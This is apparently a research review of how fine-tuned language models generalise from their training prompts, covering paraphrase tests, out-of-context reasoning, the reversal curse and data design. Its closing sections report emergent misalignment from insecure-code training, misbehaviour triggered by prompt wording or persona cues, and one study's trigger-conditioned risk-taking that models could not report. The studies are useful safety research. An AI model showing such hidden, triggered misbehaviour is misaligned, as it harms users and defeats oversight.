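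At 8 billion parameters, S fell after training with the short instruction and rose after training with the detailed one. Neither change is clear by itself, but the difference between the two results is (0.0103, 95% confidence interval 0.0021 to 0.0173). This difference had the same sign in all three runs, and a third training instruction of intermediate detail differed from the short one by almost the same amount. The average score improved with both main instructions, so a higher average did not guarantee steadier performance. After training with the detailed instruction, the model did worst on the barest paraphrase, "Does the passage answer the query?", scoring 0.69 compared with the untuned model's 0.70.

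The cause is hard to identify because the training instructions differed in both length and strictness, and three instructions are too few to separate the two. Gemma showed a gap in the same direction, but it was small enough to be chance, and Mistral showed no gap. Model size alone therefore does not explain when the training instruction matters.

### When the scoring changes the conclusion

The relevance test compared the probabilities of the two labels rather than letting the model write freely. To see whether this mattered, Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on ESCI, a dataset of shopping searches, and scored the same models by free generation, in which the model wrote its answer, and by forced choice, in which the tester took the label with the higher probability. With free generation, S rose from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. With forced choice, S fell from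 0.0136 to 0.0119 for one instruction and barely changed, to 0.0138, for the other.

Badly formatted answers cannot explain the reversal, because the models wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time. But the differences are small. The accuracies before fine-tuning are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests the test set has 600 items. If so, the increases in S amount to only one to three items.

The ESCI tests included the training instructions. The model trained on one of them got 70.3% of free-generation answers right under that instruction, and 65.7–68.3% under the other nine. Excluding that instruction, the standard deviation of the reported accuracies falls after fine-tuning, from about 0.012 to 0.008. For the model trained on the other instruction, the standard deviation still rises when its training instruction is excluded. At least part of the apparent increase in variation therefore came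 from higher accuracy on the training instruction, so a paraphrase test should leave that instruction out or report it separately.

### A single template that survived rewording

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (May 2026) gives the clearest case of models learning from one template without becoming dependent on it. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues taught 12 models to produce random numbers from a distribution specified in the prompt, and used the same sentence around the specification throughout training. They then tested four versions of the prompt: the original, one with the parameters in JSON (a structured data format), one that began with an irrelevant remark about the weather, and one phrased as a polite question. The test distributions came from families absent from training.

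The test measured the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, where zero is a perfect match. For all 12 models, the largest gap after fine-tuning was smaller than the smallest gap before it. Qwen3 14B, for instance, had gaps of 2.96–4.50 before fine-tuning and at most 0.36 afterwards. The smaller Qwen models were less consistent across prompts. One version of the 1.7B model had a gap of 1.10 with the JSON prompt and 0.53–0.73 with the others.

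The template was fixed, but the distribution and its parameters varied between examples, so the models had to use that part of the prompt to do well. The result shows that they still use it when the surrounding words change. But every version asked for one random number, so the result does not show that the models use the request itself. A model that responded to any mention of a distribution by producing a number from it would also have passed.

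Baldelli and colleagues also gave the models other tasks, with mixed results. GPT-OSS 20B was among the steadiest under rewording, and its gap varied by less than 0.02 across the four versions. Before fine-tuning, it wrote a usable multiple-choice question every time, but afterwards it did so only 21% or 35% of the time, depending on the training method. Rewording the original request would not have revealed this problem. The training examples were all short numbers, so the model may have learned to answer briefly without ignoring the request altogether.

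### Why a steady model can still ignore its instruction

The apparently contradictory findings are easier to reconcile if robustness to instructions is not a single property. One explanation, inferred from separate experiments and not yet tested directly, is that fine-tuning tends to preserve or strengthen a model's use of the parts of the prompt that vary in training and affect the answer. It does not push the model to keep using the parts that stay fixed. The model may come to ignore a fixed part, and it will then look very stable when that part is paraphrased but fail when a change to that part changes the correct answer.

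This fits the Sokoban results, where the models ignored the names of the moves until those names varied, and the random-number results, where the models kept reading the distribution. The fall in S for the search models remains ambiguous, because it would also occur if the models had stopped reading the instruction. The tweet models that passed in French but failed the inversion are a small but direct example of the conflict.

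Fixed prompts do not always make a model ignore the instruction. Some of the tweet models trained on 1/0 obeyed the inverted instruction even though the instruction had never varied in training, and pre-training may well be the reason. A model can also come to depend on a fixed part of the prompt, which probably happened to the agents that failed with a new layout. Paraphrase and layout tests are good at finding that dependence, but a tester who uses only these tests may mistake a model that ignores the instruction for the most robust one.

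One more instruction would help show whether the search models follow what they are told: "Write Relevant if the passage does not answer the query, and Irrelevant if it does." The test ranks passages by log P(Relevant) − log P(Irrelevant), so a model that follows this instruction should roughly reverse its ranking, and a model that ignores it should keep the same ranking. The untuned model's ranking under the same instruction would be the baseline.

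## Testing whether the model can state or reuse what it learned

Changing the instruction shows whether a model still reads its prompt, but the model only has to produce the kind of answer it was trained on. A harder test is to ask the model for the hidden rule, or for something that follows from it, with no training examples in the prompt. For example, a tweet model might be asked what its 1s and 0s stand for. Unless it guesses, the model has to answer from what fine-tuning stored in its weights.

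Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the model's context. The reasoning may happen while the model computes its answer or may have happened during training.

### Five hidden structures

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) built five tasks for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which a hidden fact determines the training examples, but no example states it.

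| Task | A training example gives | Hidden fact | A later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance from City 50337 to Sydney | City 50337 is Paris | Which country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How often it lands heads | Is this coin more likely to land heads? |
| Functions | A named function's output for one number | What the function does | What does it compute? |
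| Mixture of Functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no function named | Which two functions are in use | Which functions could these be? |
| Parity Learning | Whether the sum of several unknown 0s and 1s is odd | The value of each variable | What is this variable's value? |

For City 50337, the examples gave distances and directions to known cities at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not just pick a nearby city. The distances included up to 200 km of random noise to keep them from matching figures memorised in pre-training. Treutlein and colleagues hid the names of five famous cities this way, with about 5,000 examples for each, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times with different code numbers.

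The fine-tuned models' distance predictions for new faraway cities were off by 283 km on average. When asked which city the code stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time. They also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the four alternatives came from neighbouring countries, although no training example mentioned food. However, when the hidden city was Ankara, the models mistook it for Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities, because a preference for famous cities from pre-training outweighed the evidence.

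In the Functions task, each of 19 arithmetic functions had a random six-letter name. Suppose that "qwyxbb" subtracts 1. A training example is a short Python program that prints qwyxbb(20), with the answer 19. Afterwards there are several ways to test what the model has learned:

- Definition: what does qwyxbb compute? The answer is n − 1.
- Inverse: if qwyxbb(n) = −76, what could n be? The answer is −75.
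- Composition: what is qwyxbb applied to the output of another function? If the other function triples its input and the input is 5, the answer is 14.

A model that replied "x + 14" to every question about a function would be right about one of them by luck. Treutlein and colleagues therefore kept the correct answer fixed and asked about other function names, to see how often the model still gave that answer. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random each time would score 1/19, or about 5%, on this baseline.

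GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on all these questions. It could define most of the simple functions, but it had trouble with ones like 3x + 2. It beat the baseline by only 6% on composition, even though training had included compositions of eight other functions. Some differences have no obvious explanation. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but almost never defined x + 5 correctly, usually giving x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. In a separate experiment, they could define functions with large constants, such as x + 883, so a function did not have to be common in the pre-training data for the models to define it.

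### Equal validation scores, different answers

In the Mixture task, the models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly on validation data, but they did poorly when asked to pick the two functions out of five, though still better than the baseline.

In the Coins task, every model favoured 80% over 70% as the probability that a biased coin landed heads, so this answer alone did not show which coin a model had trained on. But the models trained on an 80% coin had the stronger preference, and Treutlein and colleagues could use its strength to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many examples.

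GPT-4 answered the later questions better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both. They did not fine-tune GPT-4 on Functions because it would have cost too much. On Coins, Mixture and Parity Learning, GPT-4 was no better at predicting held-out examples of the training kind, so validation scores alone would not have revealed its advantage. OpenAI may have fine-tuned the two models by different methods, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of model size.

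### A new name for an old concept

In a discussion of these results, one researcher suggested that fine-tuning needs to change very little in such tasks. GPT-4 can already discuss the function x − 176, so it must be able to represent it internally. On this account, the earliest layers register the function's name, and slightly later layers enter a state that amounts to the idea "subtract 176". The remaining layers then produce whatever output suits that idea, whether a number, a definition or an inverse.

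Pre-training has already built everything except the connection from the first stage to the second. At first, the new name activates many ideas slightly, and each training step strengthens its connection to the idea that improves the predictions. The model can then state the definition without further training, because the last stage could already do that. Training on outputs helps with definitions because both depend on the same connection, so their gradients overlap.

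One of the paper's authors agreed that this could explain the results, but said that the models learn to predict a function's outputs much more reliably than they learn to describe the function. If the connection fully explained the results, the two abilities should improve together. Another author later measured how accurately each fine-tuned model predicted each function's outputs for numbers outside the training range, and how often it stated the right definition, and found a correlation of only about 0.16 between the two.

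In one run, a model got 82% of these outputs right for the function 1.75x, but the definitions it gave included 3.5x, 2x and 2.8x. Its predictions fitted the true function much better than they fitted its own definitions, so it was not calculating from the rule it stated. The three-stage account could still be correct if fine-tuning also builds a second, more direct route from the name to the numbers, much as training strengthened both routes in the two-route example. Nobody has tested whether this happens in these models.

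Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked inside a model for the connection. They used the Locations and Functions tasks, and another in which a model learns always to take the risky option, or always the safe one, and then has to describe its own attitude to risk. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with LoRA on a single layer. LoRA adds BAx to the layer's output, where x is the layer's input, so it could add a different vector for every token. In fact the added vectors almost all lay along one line,

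BAx ≈ a(x)·v,

where v is a fixed direction and a(x) is a number. This held even for an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar.

Wang and colleagues next trained steering vectors directly, without LoRA. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's internal state. For functions and cities, they added the vector only at the code name in the prompt, and the model could then describe the function or identify the city. A single vector has little room for a table of inputs and outputs, so it more plausibly points the model to something it already represents. Wang and colleagues also found that the words favoured by the direction for safe choices included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

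This account has gaps. With LoRA on every layer, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on Functions and Locations. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting. The trained vectors also varied between training runs and looked nothing like the obvious candidate, the model's state for "London" minus its state for the code name. In another task, models learned almost perfectly to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, but could not report that they had a trigger. The study did not cover Coins, Parity Learning or Mixture. Mixture is the hardest case for this explanation because it has no name to connect to anything, so the prompt format would have to take the name's place.

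### The reversal curse

Earlier work had given good reason to expect models to fail the inverse questions. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B, which they called the reversal curse. For example, a model may learn that the fictional Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" and still be unable to name the film's director.

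*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal test using a fact, ARB, and its inverse, BR⁻¹A, where R⁻¹ is the relation that holds from B to A. "Every cat is an animal" does not imply "every animal is a cat", so a model that does not infer the second from the first has not failed the test.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that their models avoided the reversal curse because they learned simple functions, which they already knew how to invert, rather than arbitrary links between new names. This fits the three-stage account. A model already knows from pre-training that adding 1 reverses subtracting 1, but nothing in pre-training connects a made-up director to a made-up film.

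*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared putting facts in a model's prompt with fine-tuning the model on them. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had the whole celebrity dataset in its prompt, it answered the reversed questions almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on the dataset, it scored near zero, although guessing among the four names offered would have given 25%. Fine-tuning had left it with a fixed preference for names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description said. A score so far below chance is a sign of a learned habit, and is only weak evidence about whether the weights contain the fact.

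Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger structure. Lampinen and colleagues invented words for 110 categories and their properties, and the fine-tuned model reversed facts somewhat better than chance. Other facts in the training data may have helped. For example, if the training data includes the facts that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact helps a model infer that eagles are birds. Giving the facts in the prompt still worked better, and so did adding the model's own in-context inferences to the training data. When the training data gave only a category's parent, the remaining facts about that category were hard to infer by any method. All these results come from Gemini models.

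In *Connecting the Dots*, by contrast, fine-tuning worked better than putting examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 could take at most 200 examples at once, but this limit probably does not explain the difference, because going from 10 to 200 examples hardly helped. The difference more likely comes from the tasks. Lampinen and colleagues' prompts state each fact in words and leave one or two steps to infer. To identify City 50337 from a prompt, the model would have to combine many noisy distances at once, without writing anything down.

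Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason aloud about facts it had learned in fine-tuning. The model then recovered many conclusions that take several steps, including some from a second set of facts that the reinforcement learning had not covered. Strict reversals, where no chain of other facts leads to the answer, stayed hard. A model with only plain fine-tuning failed on them even with 16 attempts. The reasoning model sometimes succeeded by recalling celebrities one by one and checking each description in the direction it had learned. This ability is real, but it relies on searching through facts stored in their original direction, so anyone reporting such a test should state whether the model could reason before answering.

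A model that answers reversed questions correctly may still not have stored a single fact that it can use in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid words in the training text so that the model sometimes had to predict the name from the description. For new celebrities, this raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 45%. BERT-Large, which is trained by filling in hidden words, reached 86.4%. When the names were never hidden, both models scored 0%.

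However, the models' internal state for a fact remained far from their state for its reverse. In Gemma, a linear classifier could not tell whether a step from one fact's state led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though their test could have missed a non-linear connection.

### Which facts support new learning

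*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, October 2026) provides the most direct evidence on when learning will transfer. Mehri and Schütze took relations that models have already learned, such as the continent of each place, and replaced the answers with random animals. If "crab" replaces "Europe", for example, the training data pair Paris with "crab" without mentioning continents. They then tested whether the model also answers "crab" for Munich.

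Mehri and Schütze ran this on 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but accuracy on new places, people or companies varied widely between relations. To predict this accuracy, they fitted a linear probe to each model before fine-tuning. They reduced the model's internal state for a word such as "Paris" to a vector z of 16 numbers, predicted the continent with softmax(Wz + b), and measured how much more accurate the probe was on unseen cases than always giving the most common answer.

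Within each model, this measure correlated with accuracy after fine-tuning at 0.87 to 0.92. Recall of the original facts was a weaker predictor, at 0.63 to 0.74. A model may therefore recall that Munich is in Europe and still be unable to use that fact. When a fine-tuned model gave the wrong animal for Munich, the continent paired with that animal was among the probe's top choices more often than expected by chance. Recall accounted for fewer of the errors.

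The animal labels are as arbitrary as Horizontal and Vertical were for the tweets. When Mehri and Schütze replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, which they tried in only one model, the correlation hardly changed. So arbitrary labels don't necessarily stop a model from finding the latent structure. But this test only required more answers of the trained kind in a new wording, and Mehri and Schütze did not ask the models what the animals stood for. They also did not alter the probe's accuracy experimentally, so the correlation may not be causal.

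Some apparent generalisation is recall of facts the model learned before fine-tuning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, and their identifier codes. Afterwards, the model gave correct codes for 5.8% of the terms that it had not trained on and had previously got wrong. The gains were concentrated among 40 terms whose codes it had occasionally produced before fine-tuning, when sampled with a lot of randomness, and were negligible for the other 338.

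A model can also reach a correct inference through a process that produces false ones. According to *Generalization or Hallucination?*, models draw conclusions by associating concepts even when they are not causally related. The conclusions are true when the concepts are causally related and invented when they are not. A tester should therefore include some questions that can't be answered from the training data, and check whether the model answers them as confidently as the others.

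### When the rule is the model's own behaviour

Fine-tuned models can sometimes also describe a behaviour they have learned. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that made it broadly harmful, then on data that reversed this. The harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original and repaired models rated themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, is enough to produce such self-reports.

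However, an accurate self-description does not always reflect self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. The models' answers about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about capable AI agents in general, and other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model at least as well. The control worth copying is to ask the same question about a generic agent, which serves the same purpose as the other function names in *Connecting the Dots*.

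A model can also recognise a behaviour without connecting it to other knowledge. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. One always replies in German, another gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and the third uses words that begin with vowels. They then put examples of one chatbot's replies in the prompt, as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked for the chatbot's name and behaviour. GPT-4o could name only the German-speaking chatbot with any success, though it was better at describing the behaviours. It was less likely to name the vowel chatbot after seeing that chatbot's replies than before seeing them.

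### What a pass or a failure allows one to say

Correct predictions, a correct description and correct use are three separate findings, and each needs its own control.

| The model can | This supports the claim that | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Predict new answers | It has learned to produce the right outputs in this format | Inputs kept out of training |
| State the rule | It can put what it learned into words | The same question about other names, and to the untuned model |
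| Use the rule in a new task | What it learned is available for that task | The same task with the rule written in the prompt |

A model can have any of these abilities without the others. The model that predicted 1.75x could not define it. GPT-3.5 could define many functions that it could hardly combine. GPT-4 placed sensible bets on the biased coins but could not reliably say how biased they were. However, betting only requires knowing which side is more likely.

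Failure to describe the rule is weaker evidence about what a model learned than success, because the question is itself a changed instruction. After Parity Learning, models tended to answer 0 or 1 to any question, so for some tests Treutlein and colleagues had to show them how to answer using examples about other variables. In the Functions task, the system message told the model to act as a Python interpreter, and when asked to define a function, the model sometimes gave the kind of memory address that Python prints for one. Before concluding that a model has not learned a rule, a tester should check that the model can still answer the same kind of question about something it certainly knows.

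The obvious test for the tweet models is to ask them what "Horizontal" means. If a model answered "positive sentiment", and did not give the same answer for unrelated words, it would have stated the latent structure. It might still write "Horizontal" for a happy tweet when told to output the opposite.

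## Changing the training data to improve transfer

If a model still writes "Horizontal" for a happy tweet when told to output the opposite, the developer's main remedy is to change the training data. Customers of a fine-tuning service can change little else. They can choose different answer labels, include more instructions and formats, or reword the instruction so that it gives a different reason for the same answers. They could also search for varied examples that all push the model's weights in the same direction, but nobody has yet made this work.

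### Answer labels

Label words matter most when there are few examples. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 16 examples per class from a standard sentiment dataset. They put "It was" and a blank after each text, and the model filled the blank with one of two words.

| Word for positive / negative | Accuracy (standard deviation over five samples of the data) |
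|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7% (0.9) |
| good / bad | 92.5% (1.0) |
| cat / dog | 91.5% (1.4) |
| dog / cat | 86.2% (5.4) |
| terrible / great | 83.2% (6.9) |
| No words, new classifier | 81.4% (3.8) |

Natural words have an advantage before training because the model already has an output vector for each of them, and "great" already fits after a glowing review. The last row is standard fine-tuning, which adds a classifier with random weights, so neither class means anything at first. Swapping "great" and "terrible" did about as badly as standard fine-tuning. The gap between cat/dog and dog/cat could be chance, given the spread over only five samples.

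*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) found that the labels mattered more than the instruction. The models had to judge whether one sentence implies another. Some prompts described this task, some described a different one, and some contained an irrelevant sentence about boiling bonito flakes. With 4 to 256 examples, models learned as fast from the irrelevant prompts as from proper instructions. But swapping the labels "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's median accuracy by 22.2 percentage points after 32 examples. A misleading instruction with natural labels often led to better performance than a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog" as labels.

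Webson and Pavlick concluded that models may not use instructions as people do. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) points out that this argument relies on an assumption about how people would respond to the same prompts. The models also made at least some use of the prompt, since they did much worse when it contained only the two sentences.

The choice of labels seems to affect validation accuracy less after enough training. *SALSA* (2025) tested a newer language model on RTE, one of the datasets that Webson and Pavlick used. Before fine-tuning, the model got 85.5% right when Y meant that the first sentence implied the second, and 44.7% when N meant this. After fine-tuning, the scores were 95.4% and 94.0%.

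The labels matter more than a comparison of the last two numbers would suggest. In the tweet experiment, only the natural encodings ever produced a model that followed the inverted instruction. Natural labels are therefore the better default, even when they don't improve validation accuracy. They also don't seem to tie the model to one output format. Martin and Roger's classifier, trained to answer 0 or 1, judged individual texts more consistently across that format and "yes"/"no" than the untrained model did.

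Natural labels take almost no effort to add, but they carry their ordinary meanings. If a company uses "urgent" in its own narrow sense, the model may shift toward the everyday sense on texts unlike the training examples, so the instruction should state the company's definition.

### How many instructions

In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) measured how many different instructions a model needs before it can follow new ones. Each example gave a replacement rule and a string. The rule "iss → art", for instance, turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". They trained small transformers from random weights on a million examples and varied how many rules those examples covered.

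Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with thousands of examples of each rule, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples of each. For a fixed amount of data, adding rules helped far more than adding examples of each rule. The 300 and 1,000 thresholds apply only to this task and to models with no pre-training. The pre-trained models Qwen and Llama learned to read new move names in Sokoban from a training set of only about 4,000 moves.

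When a rule did not apply to a string, the correct answer was to return the string unchanged. Models trained on few rules returned every string unchanged, whether or not the rule applied. On a test set where half the rules don't apply, such a model would score 50% without being able to follow any instruction, so cases where the rule applies and cases where it doesn't need separate scores.

The kind of variation mattered as well as the amount. Some models were trained only on rules about strings with repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc", others only on repeated patterns, such as "abcabc", and others only on mirrored patterns. According to an earlier version of the study, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), these models could apply new rules of the same kind but scored zero on less restricted rules. Mixing repeated letters with repeated patterns did not help,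 but mixing all three kinds did when there were more than 500 rules.

Varying the inputs also reduced the number of rules required. In one test, the substring to replace occurred between 1 and 20 times in the string. With 1,000 rules, models scored 0.41 if the substring had occurred once in every training string, and 0.94 if it had occurred 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 times. With 500 rules the scores were 0 and 0.62, and with 200 both were 0.

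Pre-trained models showed a similar pattern on a harder task. Zhang, Wang and Charton fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement. When fine-tuned on few instructions, the model handled only the cases where nothing had to change.

When the total amount of data is fixed, adding variety leaves fewer examples of the main task. Zhang, Wang and Charton fine-tuned Mistral 7B to apply a set of algebra rules. As they increased the share of other rules in the training data, the model's accuracy on expressions more complex than those it had trained on first rose and then fell.

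### Many wordings of one request

Rewording the same instruction takes much less work than inventing new tasks. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write several hundred prompts for each task. They trained on eight-ninths of the prompts and kept the rest for testing. During training, they drew a prompt at random, used it for a fixed number of steps, then drew another. They tested this method, prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, on Llama 3 8B with five sets of reasoning and reading questions.

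| Training | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 8.4 |
| One human-written prompt | 81.9% | 4.8 |
| Best single prompt from an automatic search | 83.3% | 3.6 |
| Many prompts | 87.6% | 1.6 |

The gain over a single prompt is large and appears on all five test sets. But the model trained on one human-written prompt was still steadier than the untrained model on every test set, so Wei and colleagues' figures don't quite support their claim that training on a fixed prompt undermines robustness. Instruction sensitivity also fell in Choi's search models. Training on a fixed prompt seems to limit how steady a model becomes, without necessarily making it less steady than it was before training.

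The test prompts came from the same ten language models as the training prompts, so prompts written by people could still cause larger drops. Every prompt also called for the same answers, so a model that ignored the instruction would still pass.

The two-route example shows why rewording cannot fix this. A paraphrase leaves i at 1, so it does nothing to separate the route that follows the instruction from the route that ignores it. Now suppose that a share q of the training examples has the inverted instruction and the inverted answer. These examples push the instruction-ignoring route the opposite way, so the first training step changes the two weights in the ratio

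c₁ : c₂(1 − 2q).

If q is ½, the ignoring route gets no push at any step, and the model follows the instruction however large c₂ is. If q is smaller, the model may fail the inverted examples at first, but it then makes its largest errors on them, so they dominate the later steps. With enough training, even a small share of inverted examples is sufficient for the model to follow the instruction. Similarly, most of the models that Warstadt and colleagues trained needed only a small share of unambiguous sentences to switch to the linguistic rule.

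A real model could also fit these examples by reacting only to the word "opposite", which is a reason to include several kinds of changed rule. For the same reason, an inversion no longer tests out-of-distribution transfer once the training data contain inversions.

### Several formats, or one

Developers can also vary the form of the question. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 11,842 multiple-choice questions as a true-or-false statement, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and an open question. They made three paraphrases of each question in every format, and counted the question as solved in that format if the model got at least two of the three right. They then fine-tuned GLM4-9B, a Chinese open model, on different mixtures of these formats.

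| Training data | Relative size | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77% | 12% | 16% |
| Multiple choice only | 1.9 | 82% | 12% | 15% |
| 30% of questions in all formats, chosen at random | 1.9 | 90% | 17% | 19% |
| 30% in all formats, chosen for inconsistency | 1.9 | 90% | 18% | 20% |
| All questions in all formats | 4.0 | 92% | 20% | 21% |

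The multiple-choice row is the important control because it has as many training examples as the two 30% mixtures. The model became no more consistent with it, so the mixtures' improvement came from their formats and not from the extra training. Most of the benefit is available at less than half the cost of rewriting everything. Choosing the questions on which the untrained model was least consistent helped slightly here but did not reliably help with Llama 3.1 8B.

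Even the best model solved only 21% of its solvable questions in all four formats, but part of this gap comes from the measure. A model that guesses true or false at random gets at least two of three paraphrases right half the time, which inflates the number of questions it appears to solve. A model also can't solve more questions in all four formats than it solves in its worst one. After full training, the model solved 33% of the questions in the fill-in-the-blank format. The number it solved in all four formats was about 60% of the number it solved in that format, up from 49% before training. Much of the gap therefore reflects the difficulty of answering without options, though considerable inconsistency remains.

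Liu and colleagues tested only the four formats they had trained on, so their results do not show whether the model could handle a fifth. On a separate benchmark, training on all formats raised accuracy on open questions from 23.4% to 24.6%. A larger base model helped more. GLM4-32B solved 29% of its solvable questions in all formats without this training, and 33% with it.

A developer who controls the prompt can instead convert every instruction to one format. In *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained a T5 model on one collection of instructions and tested it on four others. With the original test instructions, the model gave exactly the right answer 4.6% of the time. When GPT-3.5 first rewrote those instructions in the training format, this rose to 36.3%. Some of the gain may come from the worked examples that the training format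 includes, because a crude rule that only filled in the format's fields reached 34.3%. Conversion is a sensible choice for an automated system with predictable inputs, but the model remains just as sensitive to changes in format.

### The same answers for a different reason

In all these studies, the developer wanted the model to do the task better under more prompts. Research on harmful fine-tuning data shows that the instruction can also change what the model learns from the same answers.

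*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. Some praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes the three datasets involved.

| Dataset | User's request | Model's answer | Broad misbehaviour on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
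| Insecure | A coding task | Insecure code, without warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same coding tasks | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a stated, legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |

The first and third datasets have identical answers. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the insecure code, so the model can fit the data without taking on malicious intentions. This is compatible with Webson and Pavlick's finding that the instruction hardly affected learning, because they measured accuracy under the training prompt, while models trained on the three datasets differ in how they behave under other prompts.

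Dubiński and colleagues found that training on the educational dataset could still cause misalignment. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompts included wording about preparing class materials, like the wording in the training requests. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt. With GPT-4o, the rate under the added wording was only 0.3%.

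Adding harmless data produced a similar split. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions. When the system message told it to write its answer as a Python string, as if completing code, the figure was 25%. With 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%. The models had learned to behave differently when a prompt looked like the harmful examples.

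The same could happen with a harmless task. Suppose a developer mixes the 256 tweets with thousands of varied instructions, hoping to keep the model responsive to its prompt. The model might follow instructions except in prompts that resemble the tweet prompt, which is where the developer needs it to follow them. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the possibility suggests that the variation should go into the task's own examples.

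### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned the effect of the educational dataset into a method. They added a system message asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then left it out when they used the model. In their simplest test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the message asked for capitals, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

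The message "You are a malicious, evil assistant" likewise greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A message describing a model whose code often has subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical message that left out any mention of errors did not.

Tan and colleagues think the message makes the training answers less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The one-step formula is consistent with this, because an example affects other prompts only in proportion to the model's remaining error on that example. They also taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, then tested those names in the message. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than an explicit request for capitals,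 so the account is incomplete.

Here the model learned to depend on a message that never varied in training, whereas the tweet models that failed the inversion seem to have ignored theirs. One possible reason is that "You always speak in Spanish" already led the model to the training answers, while "Evaluate the following text" did not lead it to "Horizontal". If so, a model should respond more to changed instructions when its training instruction spells out the task and the labels than when it is vague. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test on the tweets.

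Inoculated behaviour can come back under some prompts. Tan and colleagues were surprised that "You write secure code" could still trigger broad misbehaviour in models inoculated against insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the system message "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any system message, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the training message, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. The results varied greatly between training runs, and with a different inoculation message, far fewer prompts triggered the persona.

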